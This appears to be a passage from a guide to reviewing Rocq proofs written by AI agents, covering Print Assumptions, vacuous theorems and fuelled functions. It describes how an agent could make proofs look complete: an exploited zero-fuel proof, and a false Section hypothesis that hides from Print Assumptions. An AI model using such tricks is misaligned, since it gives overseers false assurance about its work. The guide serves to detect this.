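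To find the definitions that matter, a reviewer can start from each top-level statement, run `Print` on every name in it, and repeat this for the names that appear, until only standard library names are left. For `total`, this leads to `is_bits` and the wrapper `bits`. The reviewer doesn't have to understand the code of `bits` to trust its answers, because the theorem determines the answer for every input. But the reviewer should carefully read `is_bits` and any hypothesis that mentions fuel.

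The CertiCoq theorem shows why a reviewer should read every definition that a theorem statement depends on. It guarantees that the source program and the compiled program return corresponding values. For data such as numbers and lists, "corresponding" is defined as one would expect. But for functions, the definition is `True`, so any function corresponds to any other. If a program returns a function, the top-level theorem guarantees only that the compiled program also returns some function. The more detailed theorem behind it is stricter, but a reader who skipped the definition would think the top-level theorem was just as strict.

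### What `Print Assumptions` misses

The next step is to run `Print Assumptions` on each theorem in `Check.v`. The command lists everything the proof depends on, directly or indirectly, that Rocq has accepted without proof. It would report lemmas that an agent has assumed as axioms, as in Spiwack's project, theorems that end in `Admitted`, and functions defined with the guard check switched off. The reviewer then has to decide whether each item is acceptable. Baudart and colleagues' tool checks the items against a list of permitted axioms, such as those for classical logic and the real numbers.

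If a theorem depends on no assumptions, Rocq prints "Closed under the global context". It prints this for both `bits_f_correct` and `bits_loop_correct`, even though the second theorem is about a function that never produces an answer. The proof of `bits_loop_correct` has no gaps, so there is no assumption to list. The exploited proof of problem A3 also used no axioms, and choosing zero as an amount of fuel doesn't require any either.

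`Print Assumptions` looks for missing proofs, and a vacuous theorem isn't missing one. The defect is in the statement, which the command doesn't judge.

For the same reason, it doesn't list a theorem's own premises. Suppose an agent can't finish the sufficiency proof and wants to assume that halving makes a number smaller. If it declares this as an axiom, `Print Assumptions` will list it. But it could also write this:

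```coq
Section Digits.
Hypothesis halving : forall n, div2 n < n.
(* theorems that use halving *)
End Digits.
```

Inside the section, the theorems appear to have no extra premise. When the section ends, Rocq adds `forall n, div2 n < n` as a premise to every theorem that uses it. `Print Assumptions` no longer reports it because it is now part of the statement. The premise is false for 0, since half of 0 is 0. All the theorems that depend on it are therefore vacuous, and the agent could have proved them for `bits_loop` too. `Check.v` would catch this, since a theorem with an extra premise doesn't match the one the author asked for.

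### Asking for all three obligations

If users call only the wrapper, the theorem `total` is enough, because it proves total correctness. The tests in `Check.v` then mainly check `is_bits`. They are worth keeping because they add little overhead.

Often, though, an agent delivers only the fuelled function, or other code calls that function directly. The reviewer should then ask for proofs of soundness (the "returns `Some` implies" theorem), sufficiency and monotonicity, and for evaluation tests whose expected values the agent didn't choose. For an interpreter, the reviewer should also read the separate definition of which programs finish.

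An agent that has proved two of the three may argue that the last one adds little. A small function refutes this in each case, if sufficiency has its plain form: each input has some amount of fuel that works. (The theorem `enough` in `Check.v` is stronger. It requires an answer at every amount of fuel above n, so `bits_even` fails it as well as `mono`.)

| Function | Sound | Sufficient (plain form) | Monotone | What goes wrong on 13 |
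|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns `None` | Yes | No | Yes | No amount of fuel gives an answer |
| Always returns `Some 0` | No | Yes | Yes | The answer should be 4 |
| `bits_even`, which answers only at even fuel | Yes | Yes | No | `Some 4` with six units, `None` with seven |
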